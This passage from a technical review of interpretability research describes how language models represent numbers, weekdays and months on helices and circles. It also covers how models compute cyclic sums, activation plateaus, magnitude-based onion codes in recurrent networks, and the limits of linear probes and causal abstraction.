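| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation. That is more than the first nine principal components recover, even though no other nine directions capture more of the activations' variance than those components do. But the principal components do better on three of the other tasks, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

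A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect, which suggests that the original result does not come merely from the flexibility of a nine-term formula. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the rest, and removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. The helix also fits the first number well in Llama 3.1 8B, but a helix for the sum explains less of what happens at that model's final token, so Llama may add differently.

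Numbers already lie along a line in GPT-J, but circles leave much more room for error when adding them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and tried to add by summing positions along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. On a line with a hundred values, a small error is enough to land on the next number, whereas consecutive numbers on the circle with period 10 are 36 degrees apart.

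### How text produces these shapes

Prieto and colleagues' small network arranged the months in a circle because of which words occurred together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes mathematically. They start from the observation that how often two months appear near each other, adjusted for how common each word is, depends almost entirely on the time between them. For example, January and March are linked about as strongly as June and August. The researchers call this property translation symmetry.

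Word embedding methods learn, to a good approximation, from a table that compares how often each pair of words occurs together with how often it would by chance. The main components of the embeddings are the table's leading eigenvectors, patterns that keep their shape when multiplied by the table and change only in size. Because of the symmetry, each row of the table for months is the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying by it replaces every month's value with a weighted sum of all the months' values, using the same weights relative to each month. This turns a sine wave into the same wave with a different height, so the eigenvectors are waves and month number t gets the coordinates

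(a₁ cos(2πt/12), a₁ sin(2πt/12), a₂ cos(4πt/12), a₂ sin(4πt/12), …)

The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first pair of coordinates traces a circle and later pairs add smaller ripples. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning predicts an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

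The theory also explains why linear probes can read a year from a curved representation. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves as the probe uses more waves. A linear probe that predicts years accurately is therefore no evidence that a model stores years along a single direction.

The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the table to the value expected by chance, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The order comes from other words, since "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore it, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The proofs cover only embeddings that give each word one vector. In those embeddings, "May" is out of place because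 it is also a verb, whereas Gemma can use context to distinguish the two meanings.

If GPT-2 learned its circles only from the statistics of text, that would explain why it fails the arithmetic. But a task alone can also produce a shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so patterns of co-occurrence could not have produced a map. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities left out of its training, with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

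Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish value-coding features, such as these coordinates, from presence-coding features, which indicate whether something like the word "December" is present. If a shape matches how words co-occur, it may be a by-product of the text. Otherwise, the task is the more likely cause. Both causes are plausible for weekdays and months in a large language model.

### Why the circles are not flat

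*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots Mistral's representations of days and months in three dimensions and shows that the circles are less tidy than they look in two, because both loops also rise and fall along the third principal component.

They suggest that the bends make a representation more useful to the next layer. On a flat circle, a dot product with a cut-off can pick out only a single run of neighbouring months. It can detect summer, but not the months with 31 days, which are scattered around the year. With each extra dimension, the next layer can read more functions of the month with a dot product. Olah warned in the Anthropic update that what looks like noise around a clean circle may be essential to its geometry. But Karkada and colleagues get ripples from word statistics alone, so the bends don't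 prove that a model needs them. The plane seems to be enough for adding days, because the edits by Engels and colleagues worked with everything else set to its average.

Distances along a curve may also carry meaning. In GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order, but with later years further apart. The spacing fitted the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and measured distances. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after an even scale had failed, so it needs testing on other models. It also conflicts with exact translation symmetry, under which every one-year step would be the same length. Karkada and colleagues found a smaller departure from this symmetry in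 their Wikipedia embeddings, where the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars.

### Round but still linear

Engels and colleagues first called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They added "One-Dimensionally" after a discussion with other researchers, because a circle spans a two-dimensional plane but is still linear under Olah's definition if its points add and scale properly.

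The evidence that the weekday circles meet these conditions is incomplete. In GPT-2, the first principal component of the weekday cluster measures how strongly the feature is active, and the circle widens as this component increases. The shape is therefore closer to a cone, and a weaker Monday activation lies nearer the tip on the same ray, as scaling requires. The Mistral test is also consistent with scaling, because the answer still followed the angle when the researchers changed the distance from the centre. Neither result tests addition, because the interventions replaced the rest of the activation instead of leaving other features in place.

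It is harder to tell whether the helix meets the scaling condition. Doubling the vector for 10 gives the linear part of 20, but with circles twice as wide as those of any number on the helix. If 20 counts as a stronger instance of the same feature as 10, the helix fails the condition. If each number is a separate value with its own ray, a longer vector in the same direction as 10 should still represent 10, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test this.

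## Whether models use circular features as circles

A plot of months or weekdays in a ring can support three different claims. The first is that the activations lie around a circle in the right order. The second is that the model computes "six months after August" by moving around that circle. The third is that points between the named ones also have a meaning, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday could represent Monday night.

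Each claim needs its own evidence. For the shape, projecting activations onto a plane and checking their order is enough, preferably with prompts that were not used to choose the plane. For the computation, a researcher has to find where the model combines the starting month with the number of months, and show that it uses the circle there rather than another method that gives the same answer. For the gaps, *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) says that some inputs should naturally produce activations there, and that moving an activation into a gap should change the output as an in-between value would.

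The features that Engels and colleagues found are circular in shape, but for days and months, recent evidence is mostly against the other two claims.

### August plus six

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Small transformers trained only on arithmetic with remainders do compute with circles, so it was natural to guess that Llama would instead go half a turn around a twelve-month circle from August to February.

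To locate the calculation, they trained a small subspace of the activation for each quantity: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They trained each subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts would change the output as if only that quantity had changed. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

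Swaps of the two inputs at the last token of the prompt, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, worked 93% to 99% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate of swaps of the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer worked 85% to 98% of the time. This one feed-forward part therefore seems to combine the inputs. Yet the researchers could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Layer 18 had a weekday circle at the token for the starting day, but not at the last token, where the model did the calculation.

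Swaps between tasks showed that the model computed an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. When the researchers moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it output 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made a month more likely. Questions with the answer March produced 3 or 15, depending on which sum had led to March. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so that circle alone could not have represented the difference.

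The model's mistakes also fit this account. The table groups questions by the sum of the starting month or day and the number added, counting January and Monday as 1.

| Sum | Months correct | Weekdays correct | Hours correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Between one and two cycles | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Between two and three cycles | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

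If the model adds first, passing December could be hard because it must then convert a sum above 12 into a month, and that extra step can fail. Rotating around a circle requires no such step. When the model gave a wrong answer to a question such as "twenty months after October", swapping its activation into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of trials.

### Several small sums at once

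The addition itself does use circles, but they are circles for numbers, much like those in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. Each circle records the remainder after division by a different number. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the research company's plain-language account of the work, describes the model as solving a small addition problem on each circle in parallel:

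| Divide by | Remainder of 8 (August) | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Feucht and colleagues also found circles for 20 and 50. The circle for 100 overlapped strongly with the answer's subspace only in ordinary addition, where sums can exceed 100. The stray 114 is consistent with this scheme, because 14 and 114 leave the same remainder in all six divisions.

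Neighbouring numbers on the circle for 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so although this circle could in principle distinguish every number up to 100 by itself, a small error would change the answer. On the circle for 2, odd and even numbers are on opposite sides. Switching off just two neurons that write to the circle for 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as the month before or after.

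Most of the work in layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in its feed-forward layer. These neurons are more complex than the ReLU neurons described earlier, because each multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

output = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × d

Here g and u are vectors the neuron reads with, SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and d is the vector the neuron writes. Multiplication is useful for adding angles, as the standard formula shows:

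cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

No weighted sum of the separate sines and cosines gives these products. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting value and the other mainly on the number to add. For questions about hours, one neuron's g reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its u reading is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such neurons combine the two inputs through the multiplication, though they do not show that the neurons follow the formula above exactly. Each neuron responds with the period of one circle and writes to that circle. The vectors written by all of a circle's neurons add up to a vector that points at the remainder of the sum.

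The researchers tested these feed-forward neurons in layer 18 by switching off either those 28 or all the others in the layer. The cyclic questions in this table add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
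| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons are nearly sufficient within their layer but not strictly necessary. Accuracy without them stays well above chance, so other parts of the model can apparently do part of the computation.

The steering evidence is weaker. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on ordinary addition and used them to set a different sum in the middle of a question about months, weekdays or hours. On average the answer changed to match, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". They conclude that the circles at layer 18 may not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete for this reason. However, the swaps between tasks used activations the model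 had produced itself, so the evidence for addition doesn't depend on the enlarged circles.

The results for weekdays are also less consistent than those for months. Swaps between tasks worked best with Monday numbered 5, while steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, and the researchers do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. They also did not study how the model turns 14 into February. The circle of months that appears at the last token in later layers could be involved.

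### Why editing the circle still worked

Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving an activation from Monday's point on the circle to Thursday's. They took this as evidence that the circle is the basic unit of computation in these tasks. The addition result suggests a narrower reading. Their edits were at the token for the starting day and worked in early layers, before the model copied the day to the last token. Such an edit would change the answer in the same way whether the model then rotates the point or converts the day to a number and adds. The edit therefore shows that the model gets the starting day from the position in the plane, but not how it computes the answer from there.

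One group studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the other studied Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral may rotate circular features, and Feucht and colleagues don't assume that their mechanism exists in other models.

Work on Qwen models also suggests that a shared shape doesn't imply a shared computation. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (Desai and Pendharkar, 2026) looked for circular representations and for circuits in nine kinds of cyclic task, and found both in seven. It then transplanted activations from the circuit for one task into another. The transplants restored the answer much better, by 0.651 on a normalised scale, when both tasks moved by the same amount in the same direction. If a matching circle were enough, the size of the step should have mattered much less. The circuits for different tasks also had few neurons in common, with a median overlap of 12%. Llama reuses its addition neurons across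 tasks, but the comparison is loose because the Llama result covers a single layer.

A model may represent a quantity along a curve but compute with a linear representation of it instead. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a model compares two numbers using linear representations of them, although the same numbers also lie on a curve. The evidence that a model computes with a curve is stronger for counting characters in a line of text, so whether models use curved representations has to be determined case by case.

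### Activation plateaus

The claim about gaps is separate, because a model could store Monday night between Monday and Tuesday without using the circle for arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues tested the claim using a property of transformers called activation plateaus.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, and gradually shifted the mixture from one to the other. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Untrained models showed almost none of these plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. For pairs with similar meanings,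 such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large disappeared when they held the outputs of the feed-forward layers fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter, and the jumps steeper, as more layers separated the edit from the measurement.

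An invented example shows how this sharpening builds up. Let t be a position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and suppose that every layer changes it to

3t² − 2t³

After one layer, a position of 0.4 has moved to 0.35 and one of 0.6 to 0.65, so the change is still gradual. After four layers, they are at 0.10 and 0.90. Each layer moves positions slightly towards the nearest day, and over several layers this makes the change abrupt.

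This can explain a result that seemed to favour a continuous circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations around a weekday ring at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the output passed smoothly from each day to the next. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so a position between two days almost directly determines how the model splits probability between them. Gupta and colleagues used similar steering at layer 2 and found that the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days.

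They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and steered with

x ← x + (point on the curve) − (average for the prompt's own day)

Most of their prompts were plain sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," but the steps also appeared on the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues. In that comparison, the token changed along with the layer. The early edit was at the starting day's token, and the late edit was at the token where the model gives its answer, because the answer token contains no usable information about the day at layer 2. The GPT-2 experiments varied depth separately, which makes depth the likelier cause.

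### Seven spokes

Plateaus may also help tell natural activations from artificial ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations built from a sparse autoencoder's latents lacked the plateaus that surround natural ones. If the points between days on the circle were natural activations, they might be as stable as the points for the days.

Gupta and colleagues therefore measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 altered the residual stream near the end of the model, at many positions on and around the ring. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for changes in different directions.

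| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral, and it explains the steps. It is less useful for judging whether the gaps are natural, because a model that has to tell Monday from Tuesday must respond strongly somewhere between them. The combined measure suits that purpose better, but it differs by only 12% in Llama and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL. The researchers say that the cause of plateaus is not well understood and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

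To test whether the pattern just reflects the seven weekday words in the model's vocabulary, they removed those words from the output. This weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it.

### What could lie between two days

Time of day is the obvious candidate, since Engels and colleagues had seen phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift activations towards the next day. If time were spaced evenly around the ring, each day would cover a seventh of the circle, or about 51 degrees.

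Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that stated a clock time and then a day. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the weekday circle, mostly along a single direction.

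The researchers then tested whether the small shifts change the time of day that the model predicts. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted next. Steering up to halfway along the ring towards a neighbouring day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that ran along the ring, and steered with the remainder at the same strength. This moved the average 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. Steering in a random direction at the same strength had almost no effect. The model therefore represents the time of day in a form that a steering vector can change, but not as a position between two weekdays.

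Uncertainty about the day might also place a model's activation between those for two days, such as Monday and Wednesday. The researchers varied sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other, and read the activation at the final full stop.

As the split became more even, activations moved towards the centre of the circle. With an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain. Averaging the positions of the two days would also give a point nearer the centre, but that point would lie halfway between their directions. The activations instead stayed about as close to the direction of one day or the other as they had been when the day was certain. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of them lay along that day's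 spoke.

The researchers had to separate the two groups before averaging, because averaging activations near Monday with activations near Wednesday would have created a midpoint that no sentence produced. For neighbouring days, the spokes were too close to separate the groups cleanly, so the result is clearest for days two or three apart. The result also matches what Olah's scaling condition would predict, which is that a weaker Monday is represented by a shorter vector in Monday's direction.

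### Weekdays in ordinary text

Other inputs might still fill the gaps, so Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and studied the remaining 32,799.

Activations for the same day were initially scattered over a distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with a spacing of 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the groups overlapped and the result looked continuous. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removes any effect the preceding text has on all days alike. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

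The earlier text had mostly shifted and resized the whole set of seven points without rotating it. This suggests that the contributions from the context and the weekday add together, at least roughly, which is some support for Olah's other condition, addition. The original circle experiments did not test that condition.

The weekday feature also looks less irreducible as spokes than as a circle. Exact spokes would be a mixture by Engels and colleagues' definition. The weekdays could then be seven one-dimensional features that share a plane, with neighbouring days in neighbouring directions because they occur in similar text. Real activations scatter around the spokes, so the strict definition doesn't settle whether the feature is irreducible. Either way, the plane is still a good place to edit the day. Engels and colleagues also moved activations all over the plane, but that test doesn't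 rule out seven separate features. They recorded only the model's top answer at each point, and a wheel divided into seven sectors would give the same result.

The search through web text used only excerpts that ended in the name of a day, so it could not show where other words, such as "weekend", would lie. Some of them may lie between days even if weekday names do not.

Weekdays are also an unusually hard case for continuity because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues suggest running the same tests on concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, where a smooth curve is more likely to represent real intermediate values.

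## Encodings that linear probes cannot read

A linear probe can read a circle of weekdays, even though the circle needs two directions, because each coordinate of a point on it is a dot product. A network that stores several tokens along the same direction at different magnitudes is a more serious counterexample to the strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) found this encoding in small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores its information about the tokens read so far in a single vector, its state. The study used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of each new token enters each entry of the state.

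### Repeating a sequence

The network received a sequence of up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, followed by a marker. It then had to output the sequence in order, so its state at the marker had to contain every token and its position. During output, each token it produced became its next input.

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position would have its own subspace. To test this, they trained a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, and swapped the dimensions for some positions between two sequences. If they were right, swapping the dimensions for position 2 would change only the second token of the output. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

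Neither version worked in the smallest networks. The gates of the 64-wide network suggested why: they all closed gradually together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In the widest network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which left each token in its own part of the state. The researchers therefore designed an edit based on magnitude. To replace the token at position j, they added

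scale for position j × (vector for the new token − vector for the old token)

and learned one vector per token, along with a rule for how the scale changes with position. The table gives the accuracy of each network on the task and of each kind of edit.

| Width | Network | Linear edit, single tokens | Linear edit, token pairs | Magnitude-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
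| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A control experiment tested whether the linear edits failed only because the search for subspaces doesn't work in small networks. It used 64-wide networks trained without receiving their own output while repeating. The linear edit for token pairs reached 0.95 in these networks, so the search can succeed at that size. The magnitude-based edit reached only 0.41, so it does not fit every network.

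The edit also works on the widest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest it works because gates close in order there too, a pattern that a decaying scale can imitate. The edit's success alone therefore does not identify the encoding. The evidence for the small networks is convincing because linear edits fail on them and their gates behave as the magnitude account predicts.

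### Three tokens in one number

A single number is enough to show how such a code works. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and multiply each later position by another factor of 0.3. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1 − 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.79

The sign of 0.79 is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.21, so the second token is B. Adding 0.3 leaves 0.09, so the third is A. The method works because the later tokens can never outweigh the current one. Their combined size, 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on, stays below 0.43. Any factor below 0.5 also works. Csordás and colleagues call such codes onion representations because the decoder peels off one layer at a time.

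| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 1.39 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.61 | −0.61 | −0.79 | −1.21 | −1.39 |
| Second token | A | A | B | B | A | A | B | B |

A linear probe can identify the first token with a cut-off at zero. But the second token changes three times along the line. A dot product can only stretch or flip the line, so any single cut-off identifies the second token correctly in at most six of the eight sequences. If all eight are equally common, the best linear estimate accounts for 91% of the variance in the first token and 8% in the second.

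The code is still a sum, with one term for each position, so it meets Olah's condition that features combine by addition. But it fails his scaling condition. A vector 0.3 times as long as the one for A in first place represents an A in second place, not a weaker A. Doubling the whole activation also changes the message. For example, 0.61 decodes as ABB, but twice that, 1.22, decodes as AAB.

Whether this code refutes linear representation again depends on the definition. Garg and colleagues require only that the activation be a weighted sum of feature vectors. The code meets that definition, with 1, 0.3 and 0.09 as the vectors, so it is a linear representation even though its features are not linearly accessible. It does refute the claim that each feature has its own direction.

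Editing the code is easier than reading it. Adding 0.6 to the number for ABA gives 1.39, which decodes as AAA, so only the second token changes. But the second token of AAB is already A, and adding 0.6 to its number gives 1.81, which also decodes as AAA, so the edit changes the third token instead. Whoever uses this edit to set the second token to A therefore has to know what that token currently is.

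The same difficulty appears in a real GRU, even though its state has many entries that can shrink at different rates. On 64-wide networks, a linear probe for the whole sequence scored 0.01. A small feed-forward network, which can learn nonlinear functions, scored 0.04, while a probe that removed one token at a time scored 0.97. A generic nonlinear probe can therefore miss information that is easy to extract with the right procedure. In the networks that received no feedback, and so could not remove tokens as they went, a linear probe scored 0.89.

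The likely advantage of an onion code is that it needs fewer directions. If each combination of nine positions and 30 tokens had its own direction, 270 directions would have to share 64 dimensions. An onion needs only 30 directions, but the network can read the tokens only in a fixed order, and each token needs more precision than the last. With a factor of 0.3, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.00007. The GRUs managed this even with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many entries of the state carry redundant copies.

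### Magnitude in transformers

A transformer has less need for such a code, because attention can read each earlier token's residual stream. Layer normalisation would also erase information stored only in an activation's overall length, but not an onion with several token directions, because normalisation preserves their relative sizes. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models, which have to fit very many features into a limited residual stream, could develop similar codes, but they did not test any such models.

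Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested whether the length of an activation matters in the Pythia language models. In eight middle layers of a model with 410 million parameters, they either rotated each activation, changing only its direction, or rescaled it, changing only its length. Both methods moved every activation by the same distance. The activations were typically 15 to 25 units long.

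At a distance of 1, rotation raised the model's loss by 0.368, about 40 times as much as rescaling, which raised it by 0.009. But rescaling did more harm on a test of grammar. The model preferred correct sentences such as "the dogs run" to incorrect ones such as "the dogs runs" 89.5% of the time. At a distance of 5, this fell to 69.1% with rescaling and 87.9% with rotation.

Vardhan and Teja propose that an activation's length encodes how deep a word sits in the grammatical structure of its sentence. They found a correlation of 0.142, so depth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in length. A simpler explanation for the damage from rescaling is that later layers add their outputs to the activation, so rescaling it changes the balance between old and new information, even if no concept depends on length.

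The pattern also varies between models. In TinyLlama, which uses a different kind of normalisation, small rescalings raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. These experiments show that a vector's length can affect a transformer's computation, but they do not identify a concept encoded in that length.

Other searches have not found a clearer case. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation of a variable to compute its output. Geiger was not committed to linearity, having helped discover the onion code. In September 2026, the survey by Lee and colleagues still listed the onion code only for GRUs.

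Two papers from April 2026 report signs of nonlinear encoding in transformers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. It also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier activation. Across six models and 12 tasks, steering worked in ten model-task combinations where the logit lens could not recover the answer. A small nonlinear network could recover it in five of the ten.

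The paper concludes that the function vectors act through a nonlinearly encoded subspace. But the logit lens tests only the directions that the output step already uses, and a linear probe trained from scratch might have found the answer in other directions. The "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) has the same weakness, because it compares a nonlinear network with the model's own output step. The paper treats a large difference between the two as a sign of nonlinear encoding.

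Lee and colleagues also describe work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which a single linear map takes the activation for a country close to the activation for its capital, but researchers found no such map from companies to their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the model recalled both kinds of fact well. Linear maps tended to exist for pairs that often appear together in the training data. This is good evidence that a linear map is not the only way to retrieve a fact, but it doesn't show how the model retrieves facts without one.

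This evidence is less clear than the evidence from the small GRUs, where researchers know what the code is, can edit it and have shown that linear edits fail.

### Which colour goes with which shape

Even if every feature has its own direction, a sum of features can leave something out. Suppose one activation has to describe a red square and a blue circle. Adding the four feature vectors gives

red + square + blue + circle

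which is also the sum for a blue square and a red circle. Probes for all four features would work perfectly, but no probe of any kind could recover the pairing, because the sum doesn't contain it. This is the binding problem. It differs from the difficulty with the onion code, which contains the information in a form that linear probes can't read.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) makes the same point by comparing a duck on a capybara with a capybara on a duck, and reviews ways networks might distinguish such cases. A network could give every combination its own direction, but 1,000 properties would need a million directions for ordered pairs alone.

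A cheaper method is to multiply each object's features by a different matrix before adding them:

A(red + square) + B(blue + circle)

Swapping the colours now changes the result. If A and B are random rotations, the vectors A·red and B·red are nearly perpendicular, and they can serve as linear probes for "the first object is red" and "the second object is red". Similarly, when attention copies information, it multiplies an earlier token's vector by a matrix before adding it to a later token's residual stream. This is compatible with linear features, but it gives one concept several directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A sparse autoencoder could list them as unrelated entries, and a steering vector made from one might not affect the others.

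Networks can also spread the pairing over several tokens. For example, the stream at "square" could store a pointer to the position of the token "red". Wattenberg and Viégas cite a circuit that seems to keep track of entities in this way. Tokens that belong together could also share a label. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that some transformers mark such tokens with similar vectors in a special subspace. In our example, "red" and "square" might both carry the label (0.6, 0.8), while "blue" and "circle" carry (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product of two labels is 1 if the tokens belong together and 0 if they don't.

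A linear probe on one token would have trouble with such labels, because they could be different in every text. Only the match between them matters, so there may be no fixed direction for "belongs with the square". Attention can still use the labels, because it compares tokens through dot products of their transformed vectors. The usual argument for linear features is that a neuron can read them in one step, but a transformer can also read a relation between two tokens in one step, even though a probe on either token alone cannot.

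Grammar may be a second case of this kind. In BERT, an early transformer, researchers found a linear map M for which

‖M(t₁ − t₂)‖²

approximates how many steps apart two words are in the grammatical tree of their sentence, where t₁ and t₂ are the words' activations. The map is linear, but the distance comes from a square and from two tokens at once.

The oldest proposal binds two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. The scene would be the sum of a table for red and square and a table for blue and circle. If the vectors for the two shapes are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying this sum by the "square" vector returns exactly the "red" vector. For vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the table has almost 17 million entries, so a network would have to compress it. By 2024, the evidence that trained networks use this method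 was mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had largely negative results, while some recurrent networks showed signs of the method.

Wattenberg and Viégas present most of this as conjecture. The plain sum is clearly not enough when a single activation has to hold two objects and their properties. However, they do not measure how often each mechanism occurs in their survey, and linear probes would remain as useful as before under matrix binding.

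### When any algorithm fits any network

Nonlinear tools might find encodings that linear probes miss, but a powerful enough tool will find whatever the researcher is looking for. Sutter and colleagues, whose theorem was mentioned earlier as a reason to insist on linear maps, call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

This test, called causal abstraction, matches activations to an algorithm's variables and then swaps values. The researcher first applies an invertible map to the activations and assigns some of the new coordinates to each variable. After a swap, the inverse map turns the result back into activations, and the network finishes its run. In the linear version, the map is a rotation, as in the linear edits of the GRUs.

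The theorem covers every algorithm that solves the task and lets the map be any invertible function. It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
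- The network itself solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real models, and prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random starting weights, if rounding is ignored. Under these assumptions, the map can act as a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can compute any variable in the algorithm and write it to a coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can look up the answer the algorithm would give and supply activations that make the network produce it, so the test succeeds because of what the map computes.

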